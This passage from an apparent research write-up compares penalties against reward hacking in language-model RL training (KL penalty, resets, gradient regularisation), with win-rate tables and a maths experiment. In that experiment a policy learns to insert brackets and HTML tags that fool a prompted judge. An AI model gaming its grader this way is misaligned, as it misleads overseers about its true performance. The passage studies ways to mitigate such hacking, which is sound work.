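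| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the whole pipeline, including reward model training, was run with three seeds. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 28.3% to 25.1%, 29.2% to 27.6% and 40.2% to 38.5%. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4%.

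Win rates differ far more between pipelines than between methods. With the same KL penalty, the win rate ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across pipelines, and was highest in the one with the most accurate reward model. The starting policies also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward model alone, but reward model quality clearly still mattered even with a better policy penalty.

All the reward models in this comparison used the plain loss, and none of the competing methods regularised them. The results therefore show that developers can reduce reward hacking considerably without changing the reward model's loss. They don't show whether a penalty in that loss would still help once the policy has gradient regularisation. It might, because the two could correct different errors. A reward model may overrate lists or long answers consistently across a wide range of texts. Gradient regularisation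 would not correct such a bias, because the reward would be flat across those texts. Correcting it requires better data or a penalty aimed at that feature.

Gradient regularisation can also be used without a trained reward model. The researchers trained a small policy on school mathematics problems with a prompted language model as the judge. Without a penalty, the policy learned to add brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge, and its true accuracy ended at 20.7%. It reached 24.2% with a KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. A prompted judge has no preference loss to add a term to, so protection has to come from the policy's training or from a better judge.
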